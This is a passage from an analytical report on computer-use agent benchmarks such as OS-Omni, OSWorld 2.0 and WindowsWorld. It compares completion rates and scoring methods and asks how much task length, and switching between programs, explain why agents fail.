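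Wang and colleagues contrast Claude Opus 5's 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro with its 83.4% on OSWorld. OSWorld's tasks are mostly short and use an average of 1.34 programs, and its score is the share of tasks whose final state passed a script's check. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are longer and use an average of 3.45 programs, and its score is the share of tasks in which a model judged that the agent had completed every possible subgoal. The 7.7-point gap reflects different tasks as well as different scoring, so it doesn't measure how much OSWorld's scripts inflate its scores.

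The two figures may also come from different models. The paper's abstract gives 83.4% for Opus 5, but its results section attributes the figure only to "the top Opus model". The comparison is clearer for MiniMax M3, which scored 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro and 75.2% on OSWorld. That 46-point gap shows how poorly an OSWorld score can predict results on longer tasks with more programs, although it's still unclear how much of the gap comes from the tasks and how much from the scoring.

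The subgoal method is most useful for showing what happened during an attempt. In one case, Opus 5 spent 59 steps in a row on actions unrelated to the goal. If an agent recovers from such a detour and finishes the task, a script that checks only the final files gives it the same score as an agent that made no detour. But because the subgoal method leaves out impossible subgoals, it can count a task as complete even though part of what the user asked for remains undone.

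## How often do agents finish such tasks, and is changing programs hard in itself?

The best current agents finish about two-thirds of the tasks on OS-Omni, which take a person a little over three minutes on average. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours, the best completion rates are between 30% and 45%. Many of these tasks involve several programs, but they are also long, so the scores alone don't show that changing programs is the hard part. In a small comparison of WindowsWorld tasks of roughly equal length, agents did much worse when a task used several programs. Newer results suggest that this gap is now much smaller for the strongest models.

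### Tasks that take minutes

Shen and colleagues ran nine models on OS-Omni, using only screenshots. They also tested people who had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks before. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed by people and the four best models.

| Where the task runs | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
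| Ubuntu | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 | 62.5 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 22.9 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 22.9 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 | 16.7 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Average | 77.3 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 58.6 | 30.4 |

The average gives the seven rows above it equal weight, so the 12 desktop-and-phone workflows count as much as the 48 Windows tasks. If every task counts equally, GPT-6 Astra is just ahead, with 201 of the 300 tasks to Opus 5.5's 200, so the two models are effectively tied.

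People did about equally well on every operating system, but the agents' results varied widely. Gemini 4 Argon completed 95.8% of the Ubuntu tasks and 18.8% of the iOS tasks. All three leading models beat people on Ubuntu, but on macOS the best of them was 25.6 points behind people. This is possibly because OSWorld also runs on Ubuntu, so developers have had years to train agents on similar tasks, though this is a guess.

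People failed almost a quarter of the tasks, and someone who used the same programs every day would probably do better, so the human scores aren't an upper limit either.

Opus 5.5 completed ten of the 12 desktop-and-phone workflows, equal to the human rate. These tasks require the agent to move files between two devices, but 12 tasks are too few to give strong evidence about handoffs. Each task is worth 8.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus's success rate runs from about 55% to 95%.

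It is fairer to compare each model's workflow results with its own results on ordinary tasks for the same systems. Half of the 12 workflows pair an Android phone with Ubuntu, and half pair one with Windows. If phone and desktop count equally, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both average about 78% on ordinary tasks. At that rate, each would finish nine workflows. Opus finished ten and GPT-6 Astra finished seven. Gemini 4 Argon averages 72%, so it would finish eight or nine, but it finished six.

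Two of the three models did somewhat worse when they had to use both devices, by two or three tasks each. Switching between devices may have caused the drop, but it could also be chance, or these workflows could be harder than the single-device tasks for other reasons. The step limits also differ, with 300 to 650 steps allowed for these workflows and 300 for the rest of the benchmark.

OS-Omni has 53 cross-application tasks, but its main results report success by platform, with no separate rate for these tasks. Shen and colleagues write that cross-application tasks are harder than single-application commands, which is plausible given the errors they describe. To measure the difference, they would need completion rates for both kinds of task and a way to account for task length.

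### Tasks that take an hour or more

In June 2026, the best agent on *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%. Scores have risen a lot since then. The table shows some of the results collected by Steel, which tracks published agent benchmark scores.

| Agent | Tested by | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
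| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's researchers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | The benchmark's researchers | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not listed | 72.6% |

These results show clear progress, but they don't support a precise ranking. The benchmark's August release changed the tasks and grading used in June. Anthropic changed both again for its Fable 5.1 run, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra only on the offline tasks. Snorkel AI and Simular helped create the benchmark, so even their tests aren't fully independent of it.

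Test conditions can change a model's score considerably. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of tasks in Snorkel AI's run in the table, but Snorkel's own leaderboard lists 44.3%. That difference of almost 13 points is larger than the gap between Opus 4.8 and Muse Spark 1.3. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 in the table could come partly from the test conditions.

The ranking of agents also depends on which score is used. Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completes fewer tasks. Steel ranks agents by partial score because that score separates them better, while Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts only completed tasks. The completion rate is more useful to a user who wants an expense claim submitted.

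Agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations of response times, the new model took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. Forty minutes is less than half the human median of 1.6 hours, but it doesn't include the time a person spends checking the agent's work and fixing any errors.

Anthropic and OpenAI released still newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Steel lists no *OSWorld 2.0* score for either. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows, lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2.

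OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra's lead at 5.5 points instead of 0.6, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also notes that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model. Either way, the newest models fail more than half of these workflows. These results are only a rough guide to cross-application work because the exam covers professional tasks in general.

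### Why the two benchmarks give such different rates

A typical *OSWorld 2.0* task takes a person about 29 times as long as an average OS-Omni task. Few models have been tested on both benchmarks, and the test conditions differ. OS-Omni's agents work only from screenshots, while those on *OSWorld 2.0* can also run terminal commands.

GPT-6 Astra scores 66.1% on OS-Omni and 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*. These scores don't show that the model does better on the longer tasks, because the first counts completed tasks and the second is a partial score. Its completion rate on *OSWorld 2.0* is almost certainly much lower than 72.6%, since every agent in the table with both scores has a completion rate far below its partial score.

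At least 64.8% of tasks on *OSWorld 2.0* cross between programs, compared with 17.7% on OS-Omni. Completion rates are lower on *OSWorld 2.0*, but its tasks are also longer and require more specialist knowledge, so comparing the two benchmarks can't show which of these differences causes the failures.

### Eleven steps in one program or several

Li and colleagues tested this more directly. On WindowsWorld, they compared single-program tasks of about 11 steps with multi-program tasks of about the same length. The success rate was 46.15% for the single-program tasks and 14.29% for the multi-program ones.

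A simple calculation shows how large this difference is. Suppose every step succeeds or fails independently and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of finishing 11 steps is then the success rate per step multiplied by itself 11 times, so the rate per step is the 11th root of the completion rate:

`One program: 0.4615^(1/11) ≈ 0.932`

`Several programs: 0.1429^(1/11) ≈ 0.838`

Success per step falls from about 93% to 84%. A small difference in task length can't explain the drop in completion. At 93% per step, making the tasks a third of a step longer would lower completion only from 46% to about 45%. Tasks in several programs would have to be about 28 steps long for length alone to lower completion to 14%.

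The extra failures could all occur when the agent changes programs. If ordinary steps succeed equally often in both groups and all the additional risk falls on one handoff, that handoff would succeed only about 31% of the time. With two handoffs, each would succeed about 56% of the time. In either case, changing programs would be by far the step most likely to fail in a short task.

There are good reasons to doubt that the penalty is so large, and one is the small number of tasks. WindowsWorld has only 39 single-program tasks. With one attempt at each task, a rate of 46.15% is possible only with 6 successes out of 13, 12 out of 26 or 18 out of 39, and 14.29% requires 1 out of 7, 2 out of 14 or another multiple. If the groups contained 13 and 7 tasks, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the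 groups were larger.

Matching tasks by length also selects unusual ones. Li and colleagues estimate that an expert needs at least 9.67 actions for an average single-program task and 18.13 for an average task that moves through several programs in a fixed order. Eleven steps is therefore slightly long for a single-program task but very short for a multi-program one. The estimates for some of these short multi-program tasks are probably too low, because a task is more likely to look unusually short if someone missed a few of its actions. So the multi-program tasks may have been longer than the single-program tasks they were matched with.

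The judge model's trouble with switched windows could widen the gap too, because agents switch more often when a task uses several programs.

Step limits matter less for tasks this short. An agent that performs one action per step can waste 14 of its 25 steps and still finish an 11-step task. The limit matters more for the 50 tasks that involve a decision or calculation. These take an expert at least 27.81 actions on average, so an agent with 25 steps can't finish a typical one unless it combines several actions in a step.

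On *OSWorld 2.0*, a step limit can lower one agent's score much more than another's. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 20.3% with 150 steps and 49.1% with 500, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). Additional steps raised GPT-5.5's partial score only from 46.7% to 49.5%, and its completion rate stayed at 13.0%.

The set-up around a model can have an even larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash was the best model on WindowsWorld, with a success rate of about 20%. UiPath's agent ran on the same model, but its completion rates on feasible tasks were close to zero, as mentioned earlier. Such a score reflects the agent's set-up more than the difficulty of changing programs. The models Li and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, are also older than every model in the OS-Omni table.

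### Checking the penalty against the rest of WindowsWorld

If the 11-step results are typical, the same rates per step should also roughly predict success on all 130 of the benchmark's feasible tasks that use several programs. Of these, 80 follow a fixed order and 50 require a decision or calculation.

| Assumption | Predicted success on the 130 tasks |
|---|---|
| 93% per step, so length is the only difference | About 23% |
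| 93% per step, with one handoff that succeeds 31% of the time | About 7% |
| 84% per step | About 3% |

Li and colleagues report that the best agent scored just under 21% on tasks that involve several programs. This score fits the first row much better than the others. The length of the tasks could explain almost all of that agent's low score, with changing programs lowering it only slightly further.

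The check is rough because it uses average lengths and assumes that the agent behind the 11-step results was about as capable as the best one. If it was weaker, the best agent may simply have been better at handoffs. Either way, the drop from 46% to 14% isn't a general measure of how much changing programs lowers success rates.

### Results from newer models

OSWorld-Verified gives the clearest evidence that short handoffs no longer often stop the strongest models. In the experiments by Yu, Zhang and colleagues described earlier, Claude Opus 5 completed 89.5% of the 93 multi-application tasks. The best result on the whole benchmark was 90.2% in August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%.

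These results come from different systems, so a difference of one or two points is not meaningful. But Opus 5 completed almost nine in ten tasks that contain at least one handoff, which would be impossible if each handoff succeeded only 31% of the time. Either agents have become much better at changing programs since the WindowsWorld tests, or those tests made it look harder than it is, and both are likely.

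Wang and colleagues' results on OSWorld-Pro, given earlier, suggest the same. Three of the five models completed a larger share of tasks involving four or more programs than of all tasks in the benchmark, and the other two completed a smaller share. The differences range from 5.8 percentage points better to 5.1 points worse and average close to zero.

Most of the other OSWorld-Pro tasks also use several programs, so this comparison suggests that a fourth program adds little difficulty, but it can't show what happens when a task goes from one program to two. The subgoal judge also scored these attempts and may make more mistakes on complicated tasks.

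Agents can also fail badly at tasks that hardly require them to leave one kind of program. In MBABench 2.0, agents build financial models in spreadsheets, in 101 tasks written by experts. OpenAI's Astra running in Codex has the best result on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, passing 15.8% of the tasks. The same model in ChatGPT passed 7.9%, as did Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. These rates are far below the 89.5% for short tasks in several applications.

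A financial model needs correct assumptions and formulas that work together, and an agent can get these wrong without losing track of a window. *OSWorld 2.0* also contains demanding single-application tasks, some of which require detailed knowledge of creative or engineering software. The number of programs in a task is a poor guide to whether current agents will finish it, and the work required in each program seems to matter more.

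Handoffs still give an agent more chances to fail. A good test would prepare two versions of one request, with the same number of steps and the same information to find, but with one version in a single program and the other spread over several. Running both many times with the same agent would directly measure how much changing programs hurts performance. WindowsWorld's matched groups approximate this test, but they contain different requests.

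### What length does to a task

The evidence that longer tasks are harder is stronger. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the completion rate falls toward zero on the longest workflows, while partial scores stay high. Agents get through much of a long task but rarely finish it without a mistake.

The benchmark's scoring explains part of this. An agent completes a task only if it meets every checkpoint, and a task has about 27 on average. An agent has more chances to miss a checkpoint when a task has more of them, even if none of them is difficult.

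But Fable 5.1's failures must be concentrated in certain tasks, perhaps because one early mistake makes it miss many checkpoints or because it lacks a skill the task requires. If it met each checkpoint independently 77.9% of the time, in line with its partial score, it would complete a task with 27 checkpoints about once in 900 attempts. It actually completed 41.7% of tasks.

A similar calculation for steps also predicts too steep a fall in completion rates. People needed an average of 67.54 steps for OS-Omni tasks, and Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of those tasks, which corresponds to about 99.4% success per human step. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. At the same success rate per step, an agent would finish a task of 318 steps about 17% of the time, but the best agents now complete between 30% and 45% of *OSWorld 2.0* tasks.

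The comparison mixes human steps with an agent's tool calls, and one terminal command can replace many clicks. Agents can also correct errors they notice, so a failed step needn't ruin the task. Still, the two calculations show that multiplying a fixed success rate per step becomes an unreliable way to predict success as tasks get longer. The method is useful for comparing two groups of equally short tasks, as on WindowsWorld.

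Human working time isn't a perfect measure of difficulty either. *OSWorld 2.0* notes that tasks people find easy often remain hard for agents. The moving pop-up described earlier is one example. A person might also spend an hour renaming files that an agent could rename with a short script. Completion falls as human time increases, but time alone doesn't explain the drop.

*UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark from the automation company UiPath, shows a similar drop. Five models completed 67% to 85% of its simple interactions, such as using a single control, but only 9% to 19% of its complex workflows. These workflows include copying information from one place to another and working in imitation business software.

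People also did worse on the complex workflows, completing 61.2% of them compared with 97.9% of the simple tasks. They had not used the applications before, so this shows that the workflows were hard for newcomers in general. The agents' success rate fell further, but the complex tasks differed from the simple ones in several ways, including length, planning and the need to carry information across. *UI-CUBE* is therefore better evidence that agents struggle with complete workflows than that changing programs is the cause.

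### Is computer use already solved?

In July 2026, Steelman Labs, a company with a stake in the answer, called computer use far from solved. In September, Leon Furze, who writes about AI in education, called it largely solved. Current scores can support either view, depending on the kind of task.

The evidence that the problem is "largely solved" is strongest for short tasks. The best agent on OSWorld-Verified completes 90.2%, and the leading models outperform people on OS-Omni's Ubuntu tasks. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best computer-use model. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it "the start of the AGI era". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI sells the model, so its benchmark results are better evidence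 than the company's descriptions of it.

*OSWorld 2.0* argues that high scores on OSWorld-Verified overstate what agents can do, though it accepts that they seem to show that desktop work is largely solved. OSWorld-Verified tasks take people about two minutes and rarely involve more than one or two applications. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on them and 20.6% on the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Higher scores since then have narrowed this gap but not closed it.

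An agent will probably succeed at downloading a spreadsheet and putting three figures into a document, especially on Ubuntu. Even the best agents get work such as collecting a month's expenses from several services, checking them against company rules and submitting them completely right less than half the time. On a Mac or an iPhone, even tasks of a few minutes can't be called solved.

An agent that scores well on short tasks can still fail many times over a working day. If it completes 90% of them and its failures are independent, it has about a 59% chance of completing five in a row.
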